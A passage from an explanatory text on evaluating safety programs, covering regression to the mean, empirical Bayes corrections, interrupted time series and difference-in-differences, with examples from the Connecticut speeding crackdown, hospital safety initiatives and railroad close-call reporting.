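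For a hospital in the same health system at the same time, a null result like this means that joining the program would probably have added little to what the hospital was going to do anyway. The program might do much more in a country where nobody is paying attention to infections, because hospitals there would be doing less without it. The null result neither rules this out nor supports it, since the English figures would look the same whether the program works only where nobody else is trying or never works at all.

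Hospitals in the second phase were already giving preventive antibiotics to more than 94 percent of the surgical patients who needed them, so the Initiative could not have raised that figure by more than 6 points.

### When several measures start together

When safety improves across an industry, many separate measures have usually contributed, and it is hard to tell how much each one did. Commercial aviation is an example. After an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia in December 1974, the FAA required large airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are flying too close to the ground. The same crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which started in 1976. Around 1980, airlines began training crews to challenge each other's decisions, and in the early 1990s they installed equipment that warns of collisions with other aircraft. Flying became much safer over these decades,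 and supporters of each measure can point to the same falling accident rate.

Suppose an airline introduces incident reporting and crew training in the same year, and its accident rate falls by 40 percent. Suppose too that nothing else changed. If reporting multiplied the rate by r and training multiplied it by t, all the airline knows is that

r × t = 0.6

Reporting could have caused all of the 40 percent drop in accidents (r = 0.6 and t = 1) or none of it (r = 1 and t = 0.6), or each measure could have cut accidents by about 23 percent. Another ten years of data would make the 0.6 more precise but would not separate r from t, because both measures would be in effect throughout.

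Different start dates only partly separate the effects of two safety measures. If reporting starts three years before training, those three years may not show reporting's full effect, because staff may take years to trust the program. Airlines also train crews in batches and fit equipment one aircraft at a time, so the effects of two measures can overlap for a long time even when their official start dates are far apart.

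Reporting programs are also hard to evaluate because they are supposed to lead to other safety measures. If pilots' reports persuade an airline to change its training, any resulting improvement in safety is partly an effect of reporting. An analysis that holds training constant would attribute all of the improvement to training. But if the airline would have changed its training anyway, training is a confounder and the analysis should adjust for it. The accident rate is the same in both cases, so an evaluator has to find out why the airline changed its training.

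When two safety measures are introduced at the same time, an evaluator can't separate their effects by timing alone. The simplest evidence comes from organisations that adopted one measure and not the other. If there are none, the evaluator may still be able to separate the effects if the measures act on different kinds of accident. For example, equipment that warns pilots of high ground should prevent crashes into mountains but not runway overruns, so a fall in both can't be due to the equipment alone.

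When organisations adopt the same measure to different degrees, evaluators can also compare adoption with results. Stone, Fuller and colleagues (2012) did this in *Evaluation of the national Cleanyourhands campaign to reduce Staphylococcus aureus bacteraemia*, a study of a hand-washing campaign in England and Wales that ran while the government was pushing hospitals to reduce infections in several other ways. They compared infection rates with hospitals' purchases of soap and alcohol hand rub, which almost tripled over the four years. Medical Xpress reports that they adjusted for the timing of the other national measures and found that higher purchases went with fewer infections.

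The pattern was also fairly specific. Soap purchases were associated with less *C. difficile*, and hand rub purchases with less MRSA, which fits the fact that alcohol does not kill the spores that spread *C. difficile*. However, bloodstream infections with the non-resistant form of the MRSA bacterium did not fall. Clean hands should stop both forms, so some of the fall in MRSA probably came from measures aimed specifically at it. A reader who responded to the study called it "an assumption too far" to treat the campaign as the only cause. That seems right, although an association with purchases is still better evidence of the campaign's effect than the date it started.

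### A crackdown after a record year

Traffic accidents killed 324 people in Connecticut in 1955, the most in any year of that decade. On 23 December, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that every driver convicted of speeding would lose their licence for 30 days, or 60 days for a second offence. The state suspended 5,398 licences for speeding in the first half of 1956, up from 231 in the same months of 1955. Deaths fell 12.3 percent in 1956, to 284, and Ribicoff credited the program with saving forty lives.

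Campbell and Ross (1968), in *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding*, used this claim to show what comparing two years leaves out. The simplest problem is that chance alone could account for the fall, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of 1956 to 1955 deaths, calculated as before, runs from 0.75 to 1.03.

Starting the comparison in 1955 is a more serious problem, because that year's high death toll prompted the crackdown. A year's death toll depends partly on lasting conditions, such as the roads and the amount of traffic, and partly on luck. The worst year in a decade is likely to have had bad luck as well as bad conditions. The bad luck does not carry over into the next year, so deaths will probably fall whatever the governor does. This is called regression to the mean, and it happens because the year was picked for being extreme, not because some force pulls the numbers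 back to normal.

It would be much less of a concern if the timing had nothing to do with the death toll. Campbell and Ross note that a researcher studying the effects of a tornado or an earthquake need not worry that the previous year's statistics caused it.

They then looked at deaths from 1951 to 1959. The drop after the crackdown was less than half the size of the rise just before it, and barely larger than the drops in 1952, 1954 and 1958, so it looked like ordinary year-to-year variation. But deaths did not rise in any year after the crackdown, whereas they had gone up and down before it. Regression to the mean explains a return to normal, but not why deaths kept falling for another three years.

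Evidence from neighbouring states is similarly mixed. Deaths per 100,000 people fell in 1956 in New York, New Jersey, Massachusetts and Rhode Island as well as in Connecticut. Rhode Island is the most useful comparison because its rate had also risen sharply in 1955. It had no crackdown, and its rate fell by more than Connecticut's. But from 1957 to 1959 Rhode Island's rate rose steadily while Connecticut's kept falling, and the gap between Connecticut and the four states together widened every year.

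Connecticut's officials had chosen a more flattering comparison. When a bad summer in 1956 brought the year's deaths almost level with the previous year's, they pointed out that deaths were up 7 percent nationally. This made a flat death toll look like a success, although even the eventual fall looked ordinary next to the neighbouring states' figures.

Glass (1968), in *Analysis of Data on the Connecticut Speeding Crackdown as a Time-Series Quasi-Experiment*, tested the monthly figures for Connecticut alone and found a drop that was not quite significant at the 0.10 level. The most powerful test, which compared the change in Connecticut with those in the other four states, gave a one-tailed p-value between 0.05 and 0.07. Campbell and Ross concluded that the crackdown may have had an effect, but that there was no "unequivocal proof" of one. They added that a significant result would not have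 ruled out regression to the mean, because regression produces real drops.

The later years are the best evidence that something in Connecticut worked, but it may not have been the licence suspensions, because the State Police began a separate program of radar and unmarked cars in July 1956. The crackdown may also have slowed drivers in neighbouring states, since many of them used Connecticut's roads. If so, comparing Connecticut with those states understates the crackdown's effect.

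### How to correct for a bad starting point

Road engineers often encounter regression to the mean, because they usually improve a junction after several accidents there. Their standard correction, the empirical Bayes method, uses data from similar sites to estimate how much of a site's bad record was luck. British researchers introduced the method in 1981 and Ezra Hauer, an engineer at the University of Toronto, refined it, according to Texas A&M University's *Crash Frequency Models Part 2* (2021).

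Let x be the number of events observed at a site in a year, and let m be the site's underlying rate, meaning the average yearly count it would have if conditions stayed the same forever. Nobody can observe m. Among similar sites, m has a mean μ and a variance V. Hauer (1990), in *Empirical Bayes Approach to the Estimation of "Unsafety"*, assumes that the count at each site follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. The correction then takes three steps:

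1. Counts differ between sites for two reasons. The underlying rates differ, which contributes a variance of V, and luck adds a variance of m at each site, which averages μ over all the sites. The total variance of the counts is therefore V + μ.
2. Only the part due to V lasts. On average, a fraction V/(V + μ) of a site's distance from the group mean reflects its underlying rate, and the rest is luck that will not carry over.
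3. If nothing changes at the site, its expected count next year is therefore

expected count = μ + [V / (V + μ)] × (x − μ)

Suppose similar sites average 4 events a year, the variance between their underlying rates is also 4, and one site has just had 9 events. Half of its excess over the average is likely to be luck, so the expected count next year is

4 + (4/8) × (9 − 4) = 6.5

We can check this intuitively. If the underlying rates follow a gamma distribution, as Hauer assumes, then with these numbers the information from the other sites is exactly equivalent to one more year at this site with 4 events. Adding that year gives the site 13 events in two years, or 6.5 a year.

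Suppose the site then starts a reporting program and has 5 events the next year. A before-and-after comparison shows a fall of 44 percent, from 9 to 5. The reduction is 23 percent relative to the 6.5 events expected without the program. If events at similar sites were also falling by 5 percent a year, the expected count would be about 6.2 and the reduction 19 percent.

Even that reduction is only an estimate, because a count that should average 6.5 will typically be about 3 higher or lower, so one site can't show that the program worked. Hauer recommends pooling results from many sites to reduce the effect of chance. Pooling uncorrected results would not remove regression to the mean, because every site that got the program after a bad year would be off in the same direction.

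V is the variance of the underlying rates, which is easy to confuse with the variance of the counts. Hauer estimates V by subtracting the mean of the counts from their variance. In the example, the counts have a variance of 8, and mistakenly using 8 for V would give an expected count of 7.3.

When events are rare, the correction can be very large. One of Hauer's examples is an urban level crossing that had two accidents in five years. Similar crossings average 0.12 accidents in five years, and the formula predicts 0.48 for this one over the next five. If a railroad put up a useless sign at every crossing of this type that had two accidents in the past five years, accidents at those crossings would still fall by about 76 percent.

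In another example, a Toronto junction had five collisions of one type in three years, then none in the year after engineers changed the traffic signal. The uncorrected record suggests that the change prevented 1.7 collisions. Hauer's method reduces the expected number to 0.31 a year, then raises it to 0.40 because traffic had grown. At that rate, the chance of a year with none is about 67 percent even if the new signal did nothing.

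All of this depends on which sites the evaluator judges to be similar. Hauer illustrates this with an imaginary Ontario driver called Smith. If nothing else is known about Smith, the expected number of accidents is 0.061 a year, the average for all drivers in the province. It rises to 0.084 if Smith is 22 years old, and to 0.115 if Smith is also male. Marital status matters too, but the province's database did not include it. A large railroad or a whole state may have few comparable cases, so an evaluator may have to use its own earlier years in place of similar sites. Campbell and Ross note that the count should then regress towards the trend line rather than a fixed average.

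### When a bad year is more than bad luck

The correction can also understate the effect of a program that worked, because it assumes that the site's underlying rate stayed the same through the bad year. Hauer calls this assumption of constant risk convenient but says it "lacks the virtue of being sensible".

Suppose the site in the example used to have about 4 events a year, like the others, until its managers cut the maintenance budget. Its underlying rate rose to 9, and it had 9 events. Without a program, it would have had about 9 again the next year. If a reporting program brings the count down to 5, the true reduction is 44 percent, and the correction misses almost half of it. If the program brings the count down to 7, the correction makes a real reduction of 22 percent look like a rise of 8 percent.

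A disaster can be a sign of this kind of change. An organisation that has just had a disaster may have new equipment, heavier traffic or fewer experienced staff, and its managers may have been right to think that something had gone wrong. An evaluator who shrinks the bad year's figure towards the old average assumes that the managers were mostly mistaken.

The most direct test is the number of events after the bad year and before the program. That number should drop at once if the bad year was just bad luck, but stay high if there was a lasting rise in risk. Suppose the program in the example started a year late, and the site had 8 events while it waited. A Poisson count of 8 is about 4.4 times as likely with an underlying rate of 9 as with a rate of 4, which is decent evidence of a lasting rise. If the site had 5 events instead, a rate of 4 would be about 2.6 times as likely as a rate of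 9. There is no such evidence for Connecticut, because the governor acted eight days before the year ended.

Monthly figures for the bad year can also help. Nine events spread over the eight months after a budget cut suggest a lasting change more strongly than nine events scattered through the whole year. The evaluator should count accidents as well as deaths, since a single crash that kills thirty people can give a year a high death toll.

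Precursors are events or conditions that can lead to accidents but are more common, so they give a larger sample. On a railroad, they might include track defects found by routine inspections. If defects rose before the disaster and stayed high, the risk probably rose too. If they did not change, and inspectors were equally thorough throughout, bad luck is a more likely explanation for the disaster. Many organisations look harder for problems after a disaster, so figures from before it are more reliable.

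An investigation can establish whether the cause was new. Sometimes it finds that a dangerous condition had existed for twenty years, which means the risk did not rise in the year of the disaster and the site had been lucky until then. The old average was still too low, because twenty quiet years are not enough to measure the risk of something that happens once in fifty years. Shrinking the risk estimate all the way back to that average would again understate the effect of a program that removed the condition.

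The best evidence probably comes from comparable sites that had an equally bad year and did nothing, if any exist. If they returned to normal, the site with the program would probably have done so without it. Rhode Island was such a comparison for Connecticut in 1956. Its traffic deaths also fell, which suggests that much of Connecticut's first-year improvement would have happened anyway. But one state is a small sample, and Rhode Island may have had a good year for other reasons.

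Often the data will not show which explanation of the bad year is right. The evaluator can then report the reduction under both. In the example, it is 23 percent if the bad year was due to chance and 44 percent if the risk had risen permanently.

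## What can a single series of counts over time show?

An organisation with no comparable sites can only compare itself with its own past. An interrupted time series uses more of that past than a before-and-after comparison. The evaluator measures the outcome at regular intervals, usually monthly, for a long time before and after the program starts. They then fit a trend to the months before the program and project it forward to estimate what would have happened without the program. The estimated effect is the difference between this projection and what actually happened.

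Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, teach the method using Italy's ban on smoking in indoor public places. From 59 months of hospital admissions for acute coronary events, such as heart attacks, they estimated that admissions were 11 percent lower after the ban than expected from the earlier trend. The example suits the method well because the ban took effect on a single day, 10 January 2005, the heart responds quickly to cleaner air, and there were at least 600 admissions every month. The method suits reporting programs less well, because they tend to start gradually and work slowly, and the accidents they aim to prevent are much rarer.

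### A trend with a break in it

The standard analysis is segmented regression, which fits one line to the months before the interruption and another to the months after it. For counts of events, the usual form is a Poisson model:

ln(μt) = ln(Et) + β0 + β1t + β2Dt + β3(t − T0)Dt

- t is the number of months since the series began, starting from 0.
- μt is the expected number of events in month t.
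- Et is the exposure in month t, such as cars moved.
- T0 is the month in which the program should begin to have an effect.
- Dt is 0 before T0 and 1 from T0 onward.
- β0 is the logarithm of the event rate in month 0.
- β1 is the monthly change in the logarithm of the rate before the program.
- β2 is the sudden change at T0, or level change.
- β3 is the difference between the new monthly trend and the old one, or slope change.

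The term ln(Et) has no coefficient, so doubling the traffic doubles the expected number of events. This lets the model describe rates while using the raw counts. The counterfactual is the same equation without its last two terms, and dividing one by the other gives the effect of the program in month t:

(rate with the program) / (rate without it) = e^(β2 + β3(t − T0))

Suppose a railroad starts with 20 incidents per 100,000 cars moved, and the rate falls by 1 percent a month. A program that takes effect in month 24 cuts the rate by 15 percent at once and by a further 0.5 percent in each later month. The coefficients are then β0 = ln(20) = 3.00, β1 = ln(0.99) = −0.010, β2 = ln(0.85) = −0.163 and β3 = ln(0.995) = −0.005.

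| Month | Cars moved | Expected incidents without the program | Expected incidents with it | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100,000 | 20.0 | | |
| 12 | 100,000 | 17.7 | | |
| 24 | 100,000 | 15.7 | 13.4 | 0.85 |
| 36 | 120,000 | 16.7 | 13.4 | 0.80 |

The railroad expects the same number of incidents in month 36 as in month 24, although the program's effect has grown from 15 to 20 percent, because the extra traffic offsets the improvement.

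Many analysts, including Lopez Bernal and colleagues, write the last term as β3tDt instead. The fitted lines are identical, but β2 then measures the gap between the two lines in month 0, two years before the program took effect. In this example it would be −0.042, and anyone who mistook it for the immediate effect would report a fall of 4 percent instead of 15. *Interpretation of coefficients in segmented regression for interrupted time series analyses* (Wang, Nonzee and colleagues, 2025) cites a series of published papers that misread the coefficient. It also fits both versions to the smoking data. The drop at the start of the ban was statistically significant (p = 0.002), but the gap in month 0 was not (p = 0.18), so the same mistake would have made the ban look ineffective.

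### Choosing the date before looking at the outcome

Several dates in a reporting program could serve as T0 in the model. Suppose a railroad launches its program in January and receives the first report in February. The peer review team gets that report in April, and the railroad takes its first corrective action, moving a badly placed sign, in September. If the program works by fixing the causes of incidents, it can't have prevented any before September, so the first corrective action is a more plausible T0 than the launch or the first report.

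Dating the program's start to January would include eight months in the "after" period when the program could not have had an effect. If the true reduction was 20 percent from September onward, the average reduction over the first two years would be only about 13 percent. Treating those eight months as a transition period and excluding them from the analysis avoids this underestimate.

A launch can also make crews more alert immediately. An evaluator who expects this can include two interruptions, one at the launch and one at the first corrective action, but each adds coefficients to estimate from the same data. Using the date of the first action can also mislead. If managers moved the sign because of a summer that was bad by chance, regression to the mean would tend to lower the counts afterward even if the move had no effect.

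The lag and shape of the effect need the same thought. One new sign might produce a small, sudden drop at one place. A program that fixes another hazard every month should produce a gradual change in slope, and a safety campaign that people soon forget might produce a temporary dip. Another option, mentioned by Wang and colleagues, is to replace the 0 or 1 of Dt with a measure of how far the program has spread, such as the share of crews it covers.

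Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise evaluators to settle all this in advance, from what they know about how the program works, and not from the outcome data. The reason is that chance produces bumps in any series, and an evaluator who is free to move the date can put it next to a helpful one. Here are twelve months of invented incident counts from a site where the program does nothing:

11, 9, 12, 10, 13, 8, 12, 11, 7, 9, 8, 10

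With the planned start at the beginning of month 7, the monthly average falls from 10.5 to 9.5, or about 10 percent. If the evaluator looks at the counts and then decides that a two-month lag would be reasonable, the average falls from 10.75 to 8.5, or 21 percent. The lag doubles the apparent effect, and the evaluator could easily write a convincing justification for it.

Significance tests become unreliable for the same reason. If five possible dates gave five independent tests, a useless program would have a 23 percent chance of passing at least one of them at the 5 percent level (1 − 0.95⁵). Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real chance is lower, but still above 5 percent. Some methods search for the date openly. *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?* tested for a sudden change at a date fixed beforehand, and separately ran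 a "joinpoint" analysis, in which software looks for the months where the trend bends. Such a search can be a useful check if readers know the dates were found that way.

Evaluators often change their plans. Nguyen, Korevaar and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancies in reporting of study design and analysis methods*, compared 44 published protocols for interrupted time series with the results that followed. In 45 percent of the studies, the number of data points before or after the interruption differed from the protocol in a way that could have affected the result. In 25 percent, the measure of effect, such as a change in level or in slope, differed in a potentially important way, and none of those authors explained the difference. The researchers say there can be good reasons for such changes, but readers can't judge them without an explanation. Most interrupted time series have no published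 protocol, so the problem is probably worse across all such studies.

They advise publishing an analysis plan that covers the choices evaluators are likely to face, such as what to do if many months have no events. Researchers are also developing CARITS, a reporting guideline for these studies.

### Why the confidence interval may be too narrow

Real counts usually vary more than a Poisson model assumes, because a cold snap or a staff shortage affects many journeys at once. Ignoring this overdispersion makes the result look more certain than it is. The usual correction is to multiply the standard errors by the square root of the estimated ratio of the variance to the mean. In the smoking example, the interval for the ratio of admissions after the ban to those expected was 0.864 to 0.925 before the correction and 0.839 to 0.953 after it. The corrected interval is nearly twice as wide, which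 implies a variance about 3.5 times the mean. It still excludes 1, but it might not have if the ban's effect had been weaker.

The model also assumes that each month's deviation from the trend is independent of the next month's. In practice, a bad month often follows another bad month, a pattern called autocorrelation. If the correlation between neighbouring months is 0.5 and halves with each additional month of separation, 36 months of data estimate the average about as precisely as 12 independent months would. An evaluator can check for autocorrelation in the differences between the observed counts and the fitted line, and can use a model that allows for it if they find it.

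Seasons often cause autocorrelation because winter months resemble each other. If the series has more winters after the program than before it, it will also be biased. The evaluator can add a separate coefficient for each calendar month, or a smooth yearly wave made of sine and cosine terms. Either approach needs several years of data, because a single winter may not be typical. Of the 44 studies that Nguyen and colleagues examined, 82 percent lacked information in the protocol, the results or both about how they handled seasonality, and 77 percent lacked it about adjusting for autocorrelation.

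*The performance of interrupted time series designs* notes that estimating a trend before and after the program began takes at least two monthly counts in each period. Two are too few to measure the scatter around the trend, because a line passes exactly through any two points. Lopez Bernal and colleagues give no fixed number, because the answer depends on the size of the effect and the noise in the data. Including very old data can distort the estimate if the trend was different then.

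When the evaluator estimates trends as well as a level change, the standard error of the level change is about twice that of a simple difference between two averages, assuming independent errors and equal numbers of months before and after the program began. The evaluator therefore needs about four times as many months for the same precision. The simple difference is more precise only because it assumes that there was no trend.

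Some studies are called interrupted time series without having enough data for that design. *Clarifying the interrupted time series study design* (Svoronos and Fretheim, 2015), a letter to *BMJ Quality & Safety*, called the term "potentially misleading" for two studies the journal had recently published. One of the articles linked to the letter evaluates teamwork training in operating theatres. Its senior author, McCulloch (2015), replied under the same title that the term technically includes before-and-after studies, but agreed that it would stop being useful unless people restricted it. The label matters because readers tend to assume that an interrupted time series has accounted for existing trends, and a study with only a handful of measurements before and after the intervention has barely measured them.

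### Would the old trend have continued?

The central assumption of the design is that the old trend would have continued without the program, and no test can confirm this.

Slow changes, such as an ageing workforce, are usually not a problem, because the earlier trend already includes them. A confounder that arrives at about the same time as the program, such as a strike or a mild winter, can distort the result, but the model can adjust for it if the evaluator has measured it.

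A change in the probability that an event is recorded distorts the result in the same way. Italian hospitals had been introducing a more sensitive blood test for heart damage since 2000, and such a test finds more heart attacks among the same patients. Because the hospitals adopted it gradually, the earlier trend should already have included much of its effect. If they had all switched in January 2005, the extra diagnoses would have hidden part of the ban's benefit. A reporting program is likely to change the share of incidents recorded on the same date that the evaluator is studying.

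A bad spell just before the program distorts the results of this design more than those of a simple before-and-after comparison. Suppose a site normally has 10 incidents a month. After 21 ordinary months it has three with 16 incidents each, and managers respond by starting a reporting program that has no effect. The count goes back to 10. A before-and-after comparison shows a fall of 7 percent, from an average of 10.75. A straight line fitted to the 24 months before the program slopes upward, because the bad months came at the end. It predicts 12.8 incidents in the first month of the program and 14.8 a year later, so the program seems to cut incidents by 22 percent at first and by 32 percent after a year. The analyst should always plot the data, because a spike like this is obvious on a plot.

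An evaluator can use placebo dates to estimate how often a series shifts without any program. Suppose there are 60 months of records from before the program. The evaluator sets aside all later records, pretends that the program began in month 20, and fits the same model used for the real start date, then repeats this for each month through month 40. If the model estimates a 15 percent fall at the real date and falls at least as large at 6 of the 21 false dates, then a 15 percent fall is not unusual at this site. The false dates must come from before the program, because otherwise any effect of the program would contaminate the test.

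Testing placebo dates can show that a series often shifts on its own. It can't detect a one-time event that coincided with the program, because nothing like it happened on the other dates. To check for such an event, the evaluator can use a control outcome, which the event would affect but the program should not. For example, a program for train crews should do little about motorists who drive onto level crossings in front of trains, but snow and heavier traffic affect both these collisions and accidents caused by crew errors. If crossing collisions fell as much as crew errors, the program probably wasn't the reason. To check for a change in recording, the evaluator should choose a control outcome that the same staff record in the same database.

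Few evaluators use control outcomes. Nguyen, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *An investigation of discrepancies in outcome reporting and selective reporting bias*, found that only 19 of the 572 outcomes in the same group of studies were control outcomes, and that 24 percent of the outcomes that could show an effect were in the protocol but missing from the results. A control outcome helps only if the evaluator names it in advance and reports it whatever the result.

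### Safety huddles in 2020

A huddle is a short team meeting about current problems. In a tiered system, front-line staff pass concerns up to managers, directors and executives. *The effect of a system-level tiered huddle system on reporting patient safety* (Adapa, Ivester and Shea, 2022) examined an American health system that introduced tiered huddles in 238 clinics and 4 hospitals. It compared February to July 2020 with September 2020 to February 2021, and found an immediate increase of 778 safety reports a month (95 percent confidence interval 311 to 1,245).

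The outcome was the number of reports, so the study can't show whether patients became safer. Adapa and colleagues wanted to know only whether huddles increase reporting, and concluded that they may. Whether the study supports this conclusion depends on the baseline, the six months before the huddles, which included the first wave of COVID-19.

Reporting fell in many places when the COVID-19 pandemic began. Denning, Goh and colleagues (2020) found in *What Has Been the Impact of Covid-19 on Safety Culture?* that weekly reports at a group of five London hospitals stayed below their yearly average throughout the eight weeks after the first COVID-19 patient arrived. In six of those weeks, they were more than three standard deviations below it. *Impact of the initial response to COVID‐19 on long‐term care* covers 199 weeks of incident reports at a Dutch organisation for people with intellectual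 disabilities. Reports dropped by about 15 percent when the pandemic began and then rose by about 1.2 percent a week, fast enough that they would cancel the drop in roughly three months.

Suppose the same thing happened in a health system that normally receives 1,000 reports a month. It gets 1,000 in February, then 900, 700, 750, 800 and 850 over the next five months, and is back to 1,000 a month from September onward. Huddles start in August and have no effect. A line fitted to the counts from February through July falls by about 29 reports a month, because only February was normal, and it predicts 705 reports for September. The model would attribute an immediate increase of 295 reports a month to the huddles.

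The bias could also go the other way. If a system's reports were already recovering steadily through most of the baseline, the line would slope upward and could hide a real increase. Six months are too few to distinguish a trend from a dip and recovery. A baseline that started in 2018 would have shown the difference.

Some of the drop in 2020 probably reflected fewer patients. *Impact of New Clinical Policies during the COVID-19 Pandemic on Clinical Incidents* found that reports fell at a British teaching hospital, but the change was not statistically significant after correction for patient activity. In Pennsylvania, where hospitals must report every event that harmed or could have harmed a patient, Kepner and Jones (2021), in *2020 Pennsylvania Patient Safety Reporting*, found 5.3 percent fewer reports than in 2019, but the hospitals' rate per 1,000 patient days fell only from 32.8 in the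 first quarter to 31.5 in the second. However, Jacqmin and Crosby (2022), in *The impact of COVID‐19 on a high‐volume incident learning system*, found a 23 percent fall at an American radiotherapy department even after allowing for workload, measured as reports per 1,000 planning tasks. The huddle study's main outcome was a monthly count not adjusted for patient numbers, so a return of patients in the autumn could have raised it even if staff were no more willing to report.

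The analysis also can't separate the effect of the huddles from an ordinary difference between spring and autumn, because February is the only calendar month that appears both before and after the huddles. In addition, the model estimates four coefficients from twelve monthly counts.

The kinds of report that increased offer a little evidence about the cause. In London, reports of near misses and harmless incidents fell during the pandemic's first wave, while reports of harm did not change significantly. If reporting was only recovering from that fall, the increase should have been mainly in near misses and harmless incidents. In the huddle study those reports did increase, but so did reports of temporary harm. The huddles would explain that slightly better than a recovery would, but the return of patients whose treatment the pandemic had postponed could also explain it.

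It is quite plausible that huddles increase reporting, because a better-designed study found a large effect from a similar kind of attention. Clegg, West and Anderson (2018), in *Sustainability of Ambulatory Safety Event Reporting Improvement After Intervention Discontinuation*, tracked six American clinics for 60 months. For 15 of those months, after a training session, the clinics got monthly feedback on their safety reports. The average rate rose from 1.3 reports per 10,000 patient visits to 12.0. It dropped abruptly when the feedback stopped and was back at its old level within 16 months, while 18 similar clinics without the feedback showed no significant change. An unrelated event might have caused the rise when the feedback began, but it is unlikely that another reversed it just as the feedback ended.

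## What does a comparison group add?

If a mild winter, a new rule or a change in traffic arrives in the same month as a reporting program, the site's own records aren't enough to separate its effect from the program's. Adding records from a similar place without the program makes this possible, as long as the other change affected both places. The evaluators of the Safer Patients Initiative subtracted the control hospitals' improvement from the program hospitals' improvement, a method called difference-in-differences.

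### Dividing one change by another

For accident rates, dividing usually makes more sense than subtracting, because a mild winter is more likely to cut derailments by a tenth everywhere than to prevent exactly two at every yard. The estimate is then a ratio of two rate ratios:

effect = (rate after ÷ rate before, at the program site) ÷ (rate after ÷ rate before, at the comparison site)

Ranney and colleagues had comparison data for two of the four sites that piloted C3RS. At Site 1, they looked at human-factor derailments, meaning those the railroad blamed mainly on an employee's action. They counted the first six months of C3RS as part of the "before" period because corrective actions had not yet begun.

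| Human-factor derailments per 100,000 cars moved | Before | After | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Site 1 | 4.85 | 2.87 | 0.59 |
| Comparison site | 2.15 | 2.35 | 1.09 |

Site 1's rate fell 41 percent, while the comparison site's rose 9 percent. Dividing 0.59 by 1.09 gives 0.54, so Site 1's rate was 46 percent lower than it would have been if it had changed in the same proportion as the comparison site's.

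The degrees of freedom in the evaluators' tests imply that Site 1 had 205 of these derailments before and 137 after, and that the comparison site had 160 and 196. The standard error of the logarithm of the estimate is therefore

√(1/205 + 1/137 + 1/160 + 1/196) ≈ 0.15

and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.40 to 0.73. A reduction of this size is very unlikely to be chance variation in the counts.

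A Poisson regression gives the same answer and lets the evaluator adjust for other variables, such as snowfall:

ln(μ) = ln(E) + β0 + β1P + β2A + β3PA

Here μ is the expected number of derailments, E is the exposure, P is 1 at the program site and 0 at the comparison site, and A is 1 after the program began and 0 before. The estimated effect is e^β3, or 0.54 at Site 1.

This comparison assumes that, without the program, both rates would have changed by the same proportion. This is called the parallel-trends assumption because the two rates would then run parallel on a logarithmic scale. The yards can start at different rates. If one has always been twice as dangerous as the other because of its layout, that difference cancels out of the ratio, but the effect of anything else that changes at only one yard does not.

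### The gain that vanished at Site 4

At Site 4, derailments from all causes fell by a statistically significant 32 percent after corrective actions began, from 22 a year to 15. In the parts of the same region that C3RS did not cover, they fell by 40 percent, from 391 a year to 234. The ratio of the two changes is 0.68 ÷ 0.60 = 1.13 (confidence interval 0.83 to 1.55), so the area with C3RS did slightly worse than expected. Ranney and colleagues concluded that there was no convincing argument that C3RS had any effect there, and the people they interviewed at the site agreed.

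The evaluators had no traffic figures for Site 4. The comparison partly makes up for this because it cancels out any change in traffic that the whole region shared.

They went further and wrote that the figures for human-factor derailments "confirmed" that C3RS had no impact. Those derailments fell by 41 percent in the C3RS area and by 39 percent elsewhere, which looks like no effect, but the C3RS area had only about 27 of them in the whole study. The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.44 to 2.1, which is consistent with a reduction as large as Site 1's. The figures for all derailments don't rule out such a reduction either, because human-factor derailments were only about 17 percent of the total, so cutting them by 46 percent would have reduced the total by 8 percent.

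The evaluators reasoned that if the rate changed significantly at the C3RS site but not at the comparison site, the change was probably due to C3RS. Site 4 shows a problem with this rule. The 41 percent fall in the C3RS area was not significant (p = 0.12), but the 39 percent fall in the comparison area was (p < 0.001), because the comparison area had more human-factor derailments, about 750. Applied in reverse, the rule would imply that something had improved safety only outside the C3RS area, although the two falls were almost the same size. It is safer to test the ratio of ratios, which is significant at Site 1 but not at Site 4.

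### What else was different about Site 1?

Site 1's result is the best evidence that C3RS reduces derailments, so it deserves the hardest look.

The program site's derailment rate started at more than twice the comparison site's. The baseline of 205 derailments is too large for luck to explain that gap, so regression to the mean probably accounts for only a small part of any later drop. But a site with so many derailments may have had more problems that were easy to fix, and managers under more pressure to fix them. After 4.75 years of corrective actions, its rate was still above the comparison site's.

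Because the two sites started at different rates, the result also depends on whether the evaluator compares their changes as ratios or as differences. Suppose a new type of switch prevented one derailment per 100,000 cars at both sites. Site 1's rate would fall by 21 percent and the comparison site's by 47 percent, so the ratio of ratios would make C3RS look harmful, while subtraction would correctly show that it had no effect. In the real data, the choice hardly matters. The comparison site's rate rose by 0.20, and adding that to Site 1's starting rate of 4.85 gives an expected rate of 5.05 and a reduction of 43 percent.

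A more serious objection is that Site 1 had another safety program aimed at human factors for at least part of the time. Ranney and colleagues reply that the comparison site was in the same service unit, reported to the same senior manager, and had a similar headcount and volume of trains. Judging by the counts and rates, however, the comparison site moved about 75 percent more cars. They say that because Site 1 improved more, "something unique" was happening there.

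What was unique to Site 1 could be the other safety program rather than C3RS. The comparison rules this out only if the comparison site had that program too, and it probably did not. The railroad had suggested two comparison sites, and the evaluators dropped one because it had a competing safety initiative. This kept other safety programs out of the comparison site but left one in place at Site 1. The ideal comparison would have been a site with the other program but without C3RS.

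Dropping the site may not have changed the result much. An earlier summary, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Derailments Decrease at a C3RS Site at Midterm* (2012), compares an unnamed pilot site, almost certainly Site 1, with two other sites. The number of cars moved between human-factor incidents rose by 31 percent at the C3RS site and fell by 15 and 9 percent at the comparison sites. Incidents per car moved therefore fell at the C3RS site by 35 percent relative to the first comparison site and 31 percent relative to the second.

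Timing might help separate the two programs' effects. A large safety program started at Site 1 about 1.75 years after C3RS did and roughly 15 months after the first corrective actions. If that was the competing program, a fall in derailments during those 15 months would be better evidence for C3RS than the average over 4.75 years.

Derailments caused by track, signals or equipment would have made a good control outcome, but Site 1's managers did not give the evaluators figures for them because they believed that C3RS could affect only human-factor derailments. The figures could also have revealed a change in classification. C3RS encourages people to look for causes behind an employee's mistake, so staff may start blaming the track for derailments that they would once have blamed on the crew.

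### Checking the years before the program

Evaluators usually check whether the two trends were parallel before the program began, because nobody can observe whether they would have stayed parallel without it. The simplest check is to split the baseline period in half and calculate the ratio of ratios between the halves. It should be close to 1, since neither site had the program yet.

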